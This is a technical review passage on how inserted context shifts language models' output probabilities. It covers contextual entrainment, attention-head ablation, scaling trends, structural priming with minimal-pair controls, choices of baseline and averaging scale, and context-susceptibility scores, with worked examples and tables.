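Liu and Chu extended the study of entrainment to 26 models from seven families, and from single tokens to sentences. They inserted a sentence before a question and measured how much this raised the log-probability of that same sentence as the model's reply, averaged over its tokens. In six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (three base models and their instruction-tuned versions), the average increase was 2.02 for factual statements, so the insertion multiplied each token's probability by a geometric average of about 7.5.

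The figure of 2.02 combines the token-level effect, which is the tendency to favour words that have already appeared, with the tendency to continue a sequence that has started to repeat. Once the reply "Paris is part of France" has reached "Paris is part", it matches a sequence from earlier in the prompt, so induction can raise the probability of "of".

Like Niu and colleagues, Liu and Chu searched for heads to switch off. They trained a separate mask for each of 16 relations, then built a shared set from the heads that at least half of the masks switched off.

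| Heads switched off | Average entrainment | Accuracy without context | Accuracy with context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.02 | 77.5% | 60.7% |
| Random heads | 2.01 | 73.4% | 58.8% |
| Heads for the particular relation | 0.05 | 70.7% | 62.1% |
| Shared heads (2–4% of the total) | 1.11 | 75.2% | 64.5% |

The relation-specific masks almost eliminated entrainment, while the shared mask roughly halved it. Zheng and Shi found no such advantage for relation-specific heads, but they searched for shared heads directly and switched off the same number of heads in each condition (about 8 per cent of the total).

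The accuracy columns show that entrainment accounts for only part of the drop in accuracy. With no heads turned off, the inserted statement lowered accuracy by 16.8 percentage points. With the relation-specific heads turned off, it still lowered accuracy by 8.6 points, although the models' tendency to repeat the sentence had almost disappeared. The relation-specific masks also lowered accuracy when there was no insertion, so in practice the shared mask gave the better result.

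The accuracy losses described earlier for Llama-3.1-8B are part of a larger comparison of free answers from all six models by Liu and Chu. Average accuracy fell from 74.1 per cent to 55.9 after a true statement about another subject, and to 46.5 after a false statement about the subject of the question. The results varied greatly between models. The base version of Gemma-2-9B reversed the pattern seen in Llama-3.1-8B, falling from 57.0 per cent to 7.6 after the true statement and to 29.3 after the false one. Instruction-tuned models generally lost less, and a version of Mistral-7B lost no accuracy after the true statement.

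Liu and Chu also inserted the answer that the model had given to the question without any context. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on average, and by 27.6 points in the instruction-tuned Gemma. The inserted answer added no new claim, so something else about the insertion must have caused the loss. The models may have phrased their replies differently, which could lower measured accuracy because Liu and Chu matched the text of each reply against the correct answer.

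### Whether larger models show less entrainment

Two studies from 2026 examined how entrainment changes with model size, and their results seem at first to disagree. Liu and Chu compared 20 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that entrainment generally falls as models grow. On an opinion survey, for instance, it fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest. On factual questions, it fell for true statements about another subject but rose slightly for false ones.

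Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, found that the direction depends on the kind of context. They measured the rise in the distractor's logit in two older families of models, Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, and fitted the formula

E(N) = a × N^b,

where E is the rise, N is the number of parameters, and a and b are constants. Doubling the size of the model multiplies the rise by 2^b, so a negative b means that entrainment shrinks with size.

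| Context | b, Cerebras-GPT | Rise, 111 million to 13 billion | b, Pythia | Rise, 410 million to 12 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | −0.33 | 9.69 to 2.30 | −0.26 | 4.85 to 2.06 |
| Related | −0.14 | 7.06 to 3.90 | −0.09 | 4.78 to 3.69 |
| Irrelevant | +0.09 | 3.02 to 4.61 | +0.08 | 2.09 to 2.72 |
| Random | +0.22 | 0.82 to 1.97 | +0.16 | 1.68 to 2.78 |

In Cerebras-GPT, each doubling in size reduces entrainment by about 20 per cent for false statements and increases it by about 16 per cent for random words. Kukreja and colleagues suggest that larger models are better both at copying patterns from the prompt and at filtering out claims that conflict with what they learned in training. Random words make no claims, so this filtering would not apply to them. The researchers did not test this explanation by examining the models' internal workings.

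In both studies, true statements on a related subject cause less entrainment in larger models. For false statements about the subject of the query, such as "The capital of Germany is Munich", the studies find opposite trends with model size. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the studies use different models and one measures the logit of a single word while the other measures the log-probability of a whole sentence.

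The baselines may explain part of the difference. In Cerebras-GPT, the logit of the false answer before any insertion rose from 3.65 in the smallest model to 6.19 in the largest. With the false statement inserted, it fell from 13.35 to 8.49. About a third of the decline in entrainment comes from the higher baseline, perhaps because larger models are more likely to recognise Munich as the kind of word that could complete the sentence. For a complete false sentence, the baseline could move the other way. A larger model may assign a lower probability to "Tokyo is part of France" before any insertion, which leaves more room for it to rise. Liu and Chu do not report these baselines, so this is a guess.

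Changes in the baseline also contribute to the trend for random words in Cerebras-GPT, where half of the increase in entrainment comes from a fall in the distractor's logit when nothing is inserted. In Pythia, that baseline barely changes, but entrainment still grows. The trend also holds in both families if we measure the distractor's gain relative to the correct answer's gain. This measure avoids the problem that a single logit has no fixed zero point.

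Liu and Chu did not test random words or unrelated facts. Their closest equivalent is the opinion survey, where the inserted statement answers a different question from the one in the query. In that survey, entrainment fell as model size increased. But an opinion about immigration resembles a reply to a question about family much more than "Calculator" resembles the name of a capital city. Settling the matter would require applying both measures to the same models and contexts.

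In the survey, an inserted opinion also raised the probability of other opinion statements, including ones that neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question. This effect has little to do with repeated words. It grew with model size in every family, from roughly 0.4–0.6 per token in the smallest models to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. Liu and Chu attribute this to larger models being better at picking up the topic and style of the context. With a no-insertion baseline, the measured shift would include this effect, and more of it in larger models.

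### Using a shorter context as the baseline

When the text of interest is part of a long document, the researcher can compare many baselines instead of one. Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, predicted each token of a document from the preceding token alone, then from the preceding two, and so on up to 1,023. Each context serves as the baseline for the next longer one. For every length c they calculated the KL divergence between the prediction from the longest context and the prediction from c tokens, which here we can write as D(c). The importance score of the token that extends the context from c − 1 to c tokens is then

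score = D(c − 1) − D(c).

A positive score means that adding the token brought the prediction closer to the full-context prediction. Because D is 0 at the longest context, the scores from the second token onwards add up to D(1), the distance between the predictions from the shortest and longest contexts.

In one example, the model had to predict "birds" in a passage from a Harry Potter novel, where a character is "mortally afraid of" them. The probability of "birds" increased most when the context grew long enough to include words such as "owl" and "swoop". Across eight documents and three models (two versions of GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J), most of the improvement in prediction came from the nearest 8 to 256 tokens. But predictions of proper nouns kept improving with longer contexts, probably because a name often repeats one that appeared much earlier.

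Cífka and Liutkus warn that a high score means that a token adds something to the text that follows it, not that the token is important in isolation. Suppose a document mentions an owl twice before the word "birds". The method adds the later mention first, so that mention is likely to receive most of the credit, and the earlier one may score close to zero even though it would have been just as informative alone.

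Another difficulty is that a longer context can improve predictions even when its content is meaningless. Barenholtz (2026), in *A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language*, showed this with sequences of random tokens, in which no token carries information about any other. Perplexity is e raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so a lower value means better predictions. On the random sequences, perplexity fell as the context grew, at a rate similar to that for natural text. Presumably, the model needs some context to identify the text as random and stop predicting ordinary sentences.

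To remove this effect, Barenholtz compared each context with the same tokens in scrambled order. He took a 30-token passage from the middle of each document and extended the context before it in steps, from no tokens to 1,024. For each step he divided the fall in perplexity by the number of tokens added, then subtracted the same figure for the scrambled context. In an invented example, extending the context from 64 to 128 tokens lowers perplexity by 1.6 when the text is intact and by 0.64 when it is scrambled. The benefit of word order is then (1.6 − 0.64)/64 = 0.015 per added token.

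In ten collections of written and spoken text, this benefit was roughly proportional to 1/d, where d is the distance from the passage. A token 100 places back thus contributes about a tenth as much as one 10 places back. There are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contribute about the same in total. The average decay exponent was 1.04 when the benefit was measured with perplexity and 1.18 with log-probability. On the random sequences, the benefit was close to zero at every distance.

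Barenholtz also removed one earlier sentence at a time from 20 works of fiction and 20 talks, leaving the rest of the context in place. Removing a sentence made the predictions worse about 90 per cent of the time when it was within 32 tokens of the passage, and 55 to 60 per cent of the time when it was more than 500 tokens away. He concludes that influence is spread widely over the earlier text and fades with distance. The figure for distant sentences is weaker evidence than it may seem, because about half of the removals would make the predictions worse even if their effects were random. The five most influential sentences accounted for 30 to 51 per cent of the total positive influence, mostly because they were close to the passage.

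This test has no scrambled control. Removing a sentence also shortens the context and moves the earlier sentences closer to the passage, so part of the measured effect may be unrelated to the sentence's meaning.

### Length and position

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) describes an attempt to measure the effect of length directly. Llama-3 and Mistral models answered questions from evidence in the prompt, and the researchers inserted up to 30,000 tokens between the evidence and the question. They masked these tokens so that the models could not read them, which left the greater distance between the evidence and the question as the only difference from the short prompt. Accuracy still fell by at least 7.9 per cent in both models at the full length, which suggests that length does harm even without distracting content.

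*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) challenges this interpretation. When a model had to find information in a 32,000-token prompt, its accuracy was 96 to 99 per cent if it could read the neutral filler text, but 48 to 54 per cent if the same filler was masked. Masking leaves a long gap in the position numbering, which models never encounter in training. The paper therefore argues that the drop in accuracy from masking tokens does not measure the effect of length.

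The type of filler also affected accuracy on exam questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 59.1 per cent correctly with no filler, 57.5 per cent after 4,096 tokens of readable neutral text, and 53.9 per cent when that text was masked. Accuracy fell to 36.0 per cent after 4,096 tokens of blank space, but half as much blank space caused no such drop.

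## Control insertions that isolate one property

Comparing a run with an insertion to one without it measures the combined effect of everything the insertion changes, including the words it repeats and the length it adds. To study one property, a researcher can replace the inserted text instead of deleting it. Features that the original and the replacement share cannot by themselves explain a difference between the two sets of probabilities.

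How much a control insertion narrows the explanation depends on the text used as the control. In Niu and colleagues' queries about national languages, related and unrelated statements raised the probability of the correct answer by the same amount, while a random word lowered it. The related statement adds 0.38 to the probability when compared with the random word, but nothing when compared with the unrelated statement.

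### Four kinds of control

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a sentence's grammatical structure makes a model more likely to use that structure again. English has two dative structures for describing a transfer, the double-object form ("A teacher cooked a worker a chicken") and the prepositional-object form ("A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker"). The researcher inserts the double-object sentence and measures the probability of another double-object sentence, "The guest threw the lady the pot". The table lists four possible controls, from loosest to tightest.

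| Control insertion | Example | What it cancels | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary word | "Promotion." | The presence of some text before the target | Length, sentence form, topic, words, structure |
| Unrelated sentence | "Roger is lucky." | Also the presence of a complete sentence | Type of event, words, structure |
| Sentence of the same kind | "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney." | Also the type of event and the style | Particular words, structure |
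| Minimal pair | "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker." | Also the nouns and the verb | Structure and whatever has to change with it |

An arbitrary word placed before the target moves it away from the start of the prompt but doesn't indicate that the text consists of ordinary sentences. An unrelated sentence does both, and it can also match the length of the original insertion.

Lau, Armendariz and colleagues (2020), in *How Furiously Can Colourless Green Ideas Sleep?*, asked people to rate the acceptability of sentences shown alone, after a relevant context or after an irrelevant one. Both kinds of context compressed the ratings into a narrower range, which the researchers attribute to the extra mental load. Relevant context also raised ratings across the whole range. Without the irrelevant context as a control, the experiment could not have separated these two effects.

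An unrelated sentence can still differ from the original in too many ways to isolate one property. *Language model acceptability judgements are not always robust to context* (2022) tested whether models prefer grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones after other text. Adding more grammatical sentences from the same kind of test raised accuracy by up to 20 percentage points, while adding more Wikipedia text made no significant difference. Using Wikipedia text as a control would therefore account for the effect of length, but not for the effect of sentences that resemble the test.

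A control sentence of the same kind rules out that resemblance as an explanation. However, "pilot" and "pie" have different associations from "teacher" and "chicken", and these differences cancel only when averaged over many sentences. A minimal pair keeps the nouns and the verb the same, which removes most of these differences from each comparison.

The most closely matched control is not always the right one, because it can share the property under study. Both dative controls describe transfers, for example, so comparing against them cancels any effect that reading about one transfer has on the model's probability of describing another.

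### Two primes and one target

Psychologists have long studied people's tendency to reuse a structure they have just met, which they call structural priming. The first sentence is the prime and the second is the target. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, measured the same tendency in language models. For a target T with structure X, they define the priming effect as

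PE = log P(T | prime with structure X) − log P(T | prime with structure Y),

where the two primes form a minimal pair. In their dative example, the target is "The guest threw the pot to the lady". They calculate its log-probability after "A teacher cooked a chicken for a worker" and subtract its log-probability after "A teacher cooked a worker a chicken". A positive result means that the matching structure made the target more likely. They repeat this with ten pairs of primes for each target and take the average. Whole sentences are so improbable (around 10⁻¹⁸ on average in their data) that this difference is almost identical to the difference in log-odds.

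An earlier study, *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen, 2019), used the opposite arrangement, with one prime structure and several targets. It primed LSTMs, an older kind of neural network that reads text one word at a time, by training each network further on 20 sentences with the same structure instead of inserting a prime into a prompt. It then tested whether surprisal (negative log-probability) fell more for new sentences with that structure than for new sentences with other structures.

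Targets with higher initial surprisal can seem more strongly primed because their surprisal has further to fall. Suppose the extra training lowers the surprisal of every sentence by 5 per cent, whatever its structure. A target that starts at 60 then falls by 3, while one that starts at 40 falls by only 2. Prasad and colleagues found that the effect was proportional to the target's initial surprisal, so they fitted a straight line to this relationship and subtracted the part of the effect that the line predicted. This correction assumes that the relationship is linear and that the scatter around the line is even. Sinclair and colleagues found that neither assumption was true in their own experiments.

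Comparing two primes on one target requires no such correction, because the target's prior log-probability is the same for both primes and cancels in the subtraction. In the invented example, both primes lower the first target's surprisal by 3, so the priming effect is correctly zero.

The target's prior probability can still influence the size of the effect, since an unlikely target has more room to rise. Comparing two primes for one target is therefore safer than comparing the priming effects of two different targets.

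If we instead keep the context fixed and change the target, we learn which target the model gives a higher probability, but not how much the context contributed. Michaelov and Bergen (2022), in *Collateral facilitation in humans and language models*, compared implausible endings to short passages. One passage describes a mountain-biking accident and ends "It's a good thing he was wearing his". The models they tested almost always gave higher probabilities to endings related to the passage, such as "dirt", than to unrelated ones, such as "table". But "dirt" might be more probable than "table" after "he was wearing his" even if the passage didn't describe a biking accident.

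### Ruling out shared words

Prasad and colleagues used different nouns and verbs in the training and test sentences, but the sentences shared function words (such as "that", "the" and "by"). Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, showed that a model could pass the test without representing grammatical structure. They first replaced the LSTM with a model that predicts each word from at most the three words before it. They then used LSTMs again but shuffled the words within each training sentence, which destroys its structure but keeps its vocabulary. In both cases, for six of the seven sentence types, the effect was larger when the training and test sentences matched in type, and most of these differences were significant.

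Both effects were smaller than those in the original study, so the LSTMs may have learned something about structure as well. Kodner and Gupta object that the test only detects whether a difference exists, which can happen for other reasons. One remedy could be to use the shuffled sentences as the control and count only the effect beyond the effect those sentences produce.

Sinclair and colleagues dealt with the problem by building PRIME-LM, a new dataset of about 1.3 million prime–target pairs. They filled in sentence templates with 119 common nouns and 64 verbs, checking that each verb suited its nouns. Each part of the dataset normally has 15,000 pairs per structure, made from 1,500 targets with ten primes each. PRIME-LM covers active and passive sentences as well as datives.

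In the core set, a prime and its target never share a noun or a verb, and they don't contain words that people associate with each other. If one uses "a", the other uses "the". If a prepositional dative has "for" in the prime, it has "to" in the target. A typical prime is "A pilot bought a pie for an attorney", followed by the target "The professor sent the tea to the band". The dative pairs therefore have no words in common, but passive pairs have to share "by".

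The first results come from older models from 2019 to 2021, including several sizes of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo and versions of GPT-2 trained further on dialogue. Most models showed priming for most structures, but only the two largest GPT-2 models showed it for all four. In GPT-2 Large, the matching prime gave the target a higher probability in 60.5 per cent of cases for actives, 81.0 for passives, 65.4 for prepositional objects and 72.1 for double objects. Without priming, each figure would be about 50.

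When Sinclair and colleagues allowed primes and targets to share words, the priming effect grew considerably. Sharing the verb increased it more than sharing the nouns did. For active and double-object sentences, sharing only the function words increased it most.

Contextual entrainment explains only part of the increase in priming when the prime and target share a word. A shared noun or verb appears in both primes in the minimal pair, so a boost from repetition alone would largely cancel. The remaining increase suggests that the model also responds to where the word stood in the prime. The preposition "to", however, appears only in the prepositional prime, so repeating it directly raises the probability of a prepositional target, and this effect looks like structural priming.

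People respond to shared words differently. *The lexical boost in structural priming* (2026) found that repeating the verb strengthened priming in people, but repeating the subject did not. Earlier research had found that priming in people doesn't depend on repeated function words. A psychologist writing sentences for people might reasonably leave these words uncontrolled, but the same sentences could give misleading results with a language model.

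Putting the prime and target in different languages reduces repetition further. Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Acquisition of Shared Grammatical Representations in Bilingual Language Models*, using small models trained on English and one other language. In models that saw both languages during the second half of training, English targets were more likely after matching primes in Dutch, Spanish, Polish and Greek. Repeated words are unlikely to explain the Greek result, because Greek has a different alphabet. The effects were less consistent when the primes were in English.

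### What a minimal pair leaves

Even in a minimal pair, changing the structure changes other things. The prepositional version of the teacher sentence has an extra word, "for", and ends with "worker" instead of "chicken". The primes in the core set also have the same sequence of parts of speech as their targets, so a model could follow that sequence without representing how the phrases fit together. Sinclair and colleagues tested this by adding adjectives and phrases such as "from Cuba" to some of the nouns. The priming effect stayed positive but became smaller in several conditions, which suggests the matching sequences account for part of it.

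The effect also depended on the meaning of the primes. When they were grammatical but nonsensical, such as "the iron threw the hero to the chocolate", the effect became negative for active and prepositional targets and remained positive, though smaller, for passive and double-object targets.

The control must also match the amount of inserted text. In one experiment, Sinclair and colleagues placed up to five matching primes before a target and found that the priming effect grew with each one. But they always subtracted the target's log-probability after a single non-matching prime. The growth could therefore come partly from the longer context, or from having more sentences of the same general kind. An equal number of non-matching primes would have been a better control.

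Another possibility is that one of the two primes makes all the targets more likely. In the smallest dialogue model, passive primes raised the probability of active targets more than active primes did. Sinclair and colleagues call this biased priming and don't accept it as evidence that the model responds to matching structures. They look instead for positive effects in both directions.

Jumelet, Zuidema and Sinclair (2024), in *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?*, repeated the dative test on GPT-2 Large and on 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, including Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral. Depending on the model, only 26 to 38 per cent of the core items showed priming in both directions. The imbalance usually favoured double objects and was greater than in GPT-2. Effects for the two structures were negatively correlated (between −0.72 and −0.77), so items with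 strong priming in one direction tended to have weak or negative priming in the other.

Part of this correlation is a product of the arithmetic. The targets "The girl gave the ball to the boy" and "The girl gave the boy the ball" begin with the same four words. A sentence's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so its priming effect is too. For a shared word w, the contribution to the prepositional effect is

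log p(w | prepositional prime) − log p(w | double-object prime).

The contribution to the double-object effect is the same expression with the terms reversed. If one prime makes "gave" more likely, that adds to one priming effect and subtracts the same amount from the other. These four words come before the point where the targets differ, so their probabilities cannot depend on whether the target's structure matches the prime's. When Jumelet and colleagues counted only the words from that point on, the correlation for the chat version of Llama 2 weakened from −0.76 to −0.52.

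Adding the two priming effects together removes the shared words entirely, along with any boost that a prime gives equally to both targets. The sum equals the change in

log [P(prepositional target) / P(double-object target)]

between the two primes. Arnett and colleagues use a closely related measure. They divide the probability of one target by the combined probability of both, which gives its share of the total. The log-odds of this share are exactly the logarithm above. The sum can be positive in a case of biased priming, if the favoured prime helps its own structure more than the other one. It doesn't show which target's probability changed, so the separate effects are still worth reporting.

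The two primes may also differ in how unusual they are. *Is In-Context Learning a Type of Error-Driven Learning?* (Zhou, Frank and McCoy, 2024) describes the inverse frequency effect, in which improbable examples influence later behaviour more than probable ones. Jumelet and colleagues found this pattern in their models. Primes with higher surprisal had larger effects, and double-object primes had stronger effects when their verbs usually appeared in prepositional sentences.

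The language models preferred the prepositional form for most verbs, which may explain why double-object priming was so strong. So a difference between the effects of two primes can reflect their rarity as well as their structure. Researchers can include surprisal in the analysis, as Jumelet and colleagues did, but all the factors in their statistical models together explained only about a quarter of the variation in priming.

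### When two baselines disagree

Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026), in *Patterns of Priming in Production*, had models write the target themselves. Seven models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters completed openings such as "The student sent the", and a classifier labelled each completion as a prepositional dative, a double-object dative or neither. The four relevant conditions were no prime, a non-dative prime, a dative prime with the other structure, and a dative prime with the structure being counted. The dative primes shared no content words with the opening. The percentages below are averages over the seven models.

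| Prime | Prepositional completions | Double-object completions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| Non-dative sentence | 8.7% | 2.6% |
| Dative with the other structure | 19.9% | 4.3% |
| Dative with the matching structure | 27.3% | 9.0% |

On average, prepositional completions are about 18 percentage points more common after a matching prime than after either no insertion or a non-dative control. But a double-object prime also raises their frequency, to 19.9 per cent. About 60 per cent of the increase over the non-dative control therefore comes from something that both kinds of dative prime share, perhaps the idea of a transfer. Only the remaining 7.4 points depend on the prime's structure. For double-object completions, a prepositional prime produces only about a quarter of the increase that a matching prime does. In every model, both structures were significantly more common after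 the matching prime than after the other dative.

However, when Pucci and colleagues checked the classifier against hand-labelled completions from three models, it was right about only 50 to 72 per cent of the completions it called prepositional datives. The hand-labelled sample, which has 100 completions for each model and condition, gives less certain results. Its figures for prepositional completions were as follows.

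| Model | No prime | Non-dative prime | Prepositional prime |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM-1.7B | 6% | 14% | 15% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11% | 8% | 19% |
| Phi-2 | 6% | 12% | 22% |

Compared with no prime, the prepositional prime raised the rate by 9, 8 and 16 points, and the increase for Phi-2 was significant after correction for multiple tests. Compared with a non-dative prime, it raised the rate by 1, 11 and 10 points, and none of these increases was significant. For double-object completions, the differences from the non-dative prime were even less clear (−2, −1 and +4 points).

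A researcher using only the no-insertion baseline would have reported significant priming in Phi-2, without knowing whether any other sentence would have had a similar effect. In EuroLLM, a non-dative sentence produced 8 of the 9 points. The tighter control can also give a larger estimate. In Gemma, the non-dative sentence lowered the rate, so the estimated effect grew from 8 points to 11.

Priming may have occurred even though the difference was not significant. With 100 completions per condition, the standard error of the 10-point difference for Phi-2 is about 5 points, so the sample could easily miss a real effect of that size. We also can't conclude that the non-dative sentence itself affected Phi-2, because the gap between 6 and 12 per cent could also be due to chance. The hand-labelled analysis did not compare the two dative structures, so the most specific evidence for structural priming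 still relies on the classifier.

The choice of baseline can also determine whether an insertion appears to have helped. In *Exploring BERT's Sensitivity to Lexical Cues using Tests from Semantic Priming*, Misra, Ettinger and Rayz (2020) tested BERT, an older model that fills in blanks using the text on both sides. For example, they placed either "airplane" or "table" before "I want to become a ___" and compared the probabilities of "pilot". Because they swapped the word instead of removing it, both prompts contained an extra word. Over 2,112 sets of words from a collection used to study priming in people, related words generally raised the target's probability more than unrelated ones, especially when the sentence gave few clues.

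When the sentence made the missing word easy to guess, that word was often less probable after a related word than after an unrelated one. In "she cooked up some eggs, ___, and toast", BERT-large gave "bacon" a probability of 0.78 after "meteorite", but after "pork", "bacon" was not among the top five predictions and its probability was below 0.03.

A related word can also appear to raise the target's probability when it actually lowers it, because the unrelated control lowers it more. Suppose a target has a probability of 0.5 with no prime, 0.4 after a related word and 0.3 after an unrelated one. Comparing only the two words suggests priming, although both lowered the probability. Misra and colleagues therefore added a stricter test, which also required the target to be more probable after the related word than with no prime. Substantially fewer cases passed, and in the more predictable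 sentences with a single-word prime, BERT-base passed less than half the time.

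## Averaging over items, wordings and contexts

A single shift comes from one query, one inserted text and one phrasing of each. Changing any of these can change the result, so researchers vary them, repeat the measurement and average the shifts.

| What varies | Reason to average over it | What the spread shows |
|---|---|---|
| Example sentences for one condition | Each brings its own words and associations | How much the effect depends on the sentence |
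| Control texts | Each control has side effects of its own | How much the estimate depends on the control |
| Wordings of the query or instruction | Models react to phrasing | Whether the effect survives rephrasing |
| Items, such as questions or word pairs | The conclusion is usually about a whole class of items | How much the effect differs between items |

### Sentences first, then items

When an item has several example sentences, researchers usually average the shifts within each item and then average the item means. This can give a different result from averaging all the shifts together if some items have more sentences than others. Suppose one item has ten sentences that each shift a probability by +0.20, and another has two that each shift it by −0.10. The mean of all twelve shifts is +0.15, which mostly reflects the first item. The mean of the two item means is +0.05.

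If every item has the same number of sentences, both orders give the same mean but not the same spread. Goworek and Dubossarsky average ten sentences for each word pair before they calculate the standard deviation across pairs, so it mainly reflects differences between pairs, though some variation between sentences remains. If the true effects of the items have a standard deviation of b, and single sentences vary around their item's effect with a standard deviation of s, the variance of the item means is b² + s²/10. With b = 0.10 and s = 0.20, the standard deviation is 0.12 for item means and 0.22 for single sentences.

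A mean shift can also have the opposite sign from most of the individual shifts. If one item in ten gains 0.50 and the other nine each lose 0.01, the mean shift is about +0.04. Goworek and Dubossarsky therefore report sign agreement, the percentage of pairs whose shift has the same sign as the mean, with a shift of exactly zero counting as half. Sign agreement in this invented example would be 10 per cent.

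Averaging over wordings needs some care, because two phrasings that look equivalent may give the model different instructions. Goworek and Dubossarsky repeated their experiment with four other phrasings of the redefinition instruction on 56 of the pairs and found the same qualitative pattern each time, but the size of the effects varied considerably. With one combination of redefinition, following sentence and query, the sentence raised a tracked word's probability by 0.52 on average when the redefinition applied "for the rest of this conversation", but by only 0.21 when it applied "for the next sentence only". The second phrasing arguably gives the model a reason to stop applying the redefinition before it reaches the query, and an average over both phrasings would not describe the effect of either.

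The form of the query also matters. Du and colleagues found that their scores varied little between two phrasings of the same yes-or-no question. The scores varied more between a question such as "What is the capital of Slovenia?" and the opening "The capital of Slovenia is", which has many more possible continuations.

### The scale can reverse the conclusion

The choice of measure affects an average even more than it affects a single shift. Suppose an insertion raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 after one query and lowers it from 0.50 to 0.40 after another.

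| Measure | First query | Second query | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability difference | +0.009 | −0.100 | −0.046 |
| Log-probability ratio | +2.30 | −0.22 | +1.04 |
| Log-odds difference | +2.31 | −0.41 | +0.95 |

The insertion makes the token less likely on average by the first measure and more likely by the other two. All three calculations are correct. If the model answered both queries equally often, it would produce the token in 20.5 per cent of cases with the insertion and 25.05 per cent without it, so the probability difference is the right measure for predicting how often the token appears. The mean log ratio shows that the insertion multiplied the token's probability by a geometric average of 2.8, mostly because of a query after which the model almost never writes the token.

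It also matters whether the researcher takes logarithms before or after averaging. The log ratio of the mean probabilities is log(0.205/0.2505) = −0.20, whereas the mean of the individual log ratios is +1.04.

A scale is most useful for averaging if the effect is about the same size wherever the probability starts. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, tested this by inserting hints into multiple-choice exam questions. They used three small reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. One hint was "A professor thinks the answer is (X). What do you think?", and other versions replaced the professor with a friend or a dog. They tested each model on 800 question-option pairs, chosen so that the hinted option's probability without the hint ranged from 0 to 1.

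Between starting probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9, the average shift in log-odds was nearly constant. Guo and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting the log-odds with the hint from the log-odds without it, and the slopes for all nine combinations of model and source lay between 0.9 and 1.1. A slope of 1 means the shift is the same at every starting probability. A slope of 0.9 would make the shift only 0.44 smaller at a starting probability of 0.9 than at 0.1.

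A given shift in log-odds changes a probability most when the probability starts near 0.5. A study that averaged probability differences would therefore report a stronger effect if its starting probabilities happened to be near 0.5, even though the hint shifted the log-odds by the same amount on every question. The result does not extend to very small probabilities, such as the 0.001 in the table. It also comes from hints that name an answer, and other insertions may behave differently.

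Individual questions still departed widely from the average, but much of this variation was consistent across hint sources. The shifts produced by the dog's and the friend's hints had correlations of 0.78 to 0.89 across the 800 combinations. Guo and colleagues also hid a model's responses to one source's hint for a given question and predicted them from its responses to the other two. The prediction error, measured by KL divergence, was about a quarter to a third of the error from using only the average shift for that source. In Qwen 3.5-2B, it fell from 0.057 to 0.015 nats. The spread across items therefore came largely from the questions and the hinted options, and collecting more samples would not remove it.

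### Averaging over contexts to form a baseline

Researchers can average baselines as well as shifts. Instead of comparing each insertion with an empty prompt, they compare it with the mean distribution over many insertions. The susceptibility score of Du and colleagues does this. It measures how much a model's answer to a query depends on which context comes before it. Let p(c) be the weight given to context c. The mean answer distribution is

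m(a) = Σ p(c) p(a | c, q),

where the sum runs over the contexts. The susceptibility of the query is then

χ(q) = Σ p(c) KL( p(· | c, q), m ),

the average persuasion score when m is the baseline. This is the mutual information between the context and the answer. It also equals the entropy (the uncertainty) of m minus the average entropy of the answer distributions after the individual contexts. A score of zero means that learning which context was present would not help anyone predict the answer.

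There is an exact relation between this score and the result for any other fixed baseline r, such as the distribution with no insertion. For every answer a and context c,

log [ p(a | c, q) / r(a) ] = log [ p(a | c, q) / m(a) ] + log [ m(a) / r(a) ].

Now multiply both sides by p(c) p(a | c, q) and sum over all contexts and answers. The left side becomes the average KL divergence from r, and the first term on the right becomes χ(q). The last logarithm is the same for every context, so summing over contexts turns its weight into m(a), and the term becomes KL(m, r). Therefore

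average KL to r = average KL to m + KL(m, r).

Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no", and it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 with no insertion, 0.9 after one context and 0.1 after another. The mean probability of "yes" over the two contexts is 0.5. The KL divergences of the two contexts' distributions from the no-insertion distribution are 0.037 and 1.146 nats, which average 0.591. Their divergences from the mean distribution are both 0.368. The remaining 0.223 nats of the average is the divergence of the mean distribution from the no-insertion distribution.

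KL(m, r) is never negative, so using the mean as the baseline minimizes the average divergence. It also removes any effect that all the contexts share. If both contexts had lowered "yes" to 0.1, the average divergence from the no-insertion baseline would be 1.146 nats, but the susceptibility score would be zero. The no-insertion baseline is therefore better for testing whether inserting text changes the answer. If the set of contexts is sensible, the mean is better for testing whether the text's content matters.

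Du and colleagues describe susceptibility as how far context can sway a model from its "original answer distribution". Their equations imply that this baseline is a mean, because they derive p(a | q) by averaging over contexts, and their experiments weight all sampled contexts equally. The word "original", however, suggests the distribution with no inserted context.

### The experiments on susceptibility

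Du and colleagues took 122 relations, such as *capital* and *highest point*, from YAGO, a database of facts. For each relation, they collected 50 real entities and had GPT-4 invent 50 more, such as a person called "Udo König". They also used templates to build 600 contexts per relation, with each entity appearing in six. These were plain statements ("The capital of Slovenia is Oz"), assertive versions with words such as "definitely", and negations. The queries were either open questions or yes-or-no questions. They tested six sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

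Contexts that mentioned the entity in the query were more persuasive than contexts that did not. Depending on the model, the difference was significant for 95 to 100 per cent of the open queries and 83 to 100 per cent of the closed ones. Assertive contexts usually scored higher than plain ones for closed queries, but not for open ones. Negation made a significant difference for most queries in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, but the direction was not consistent.

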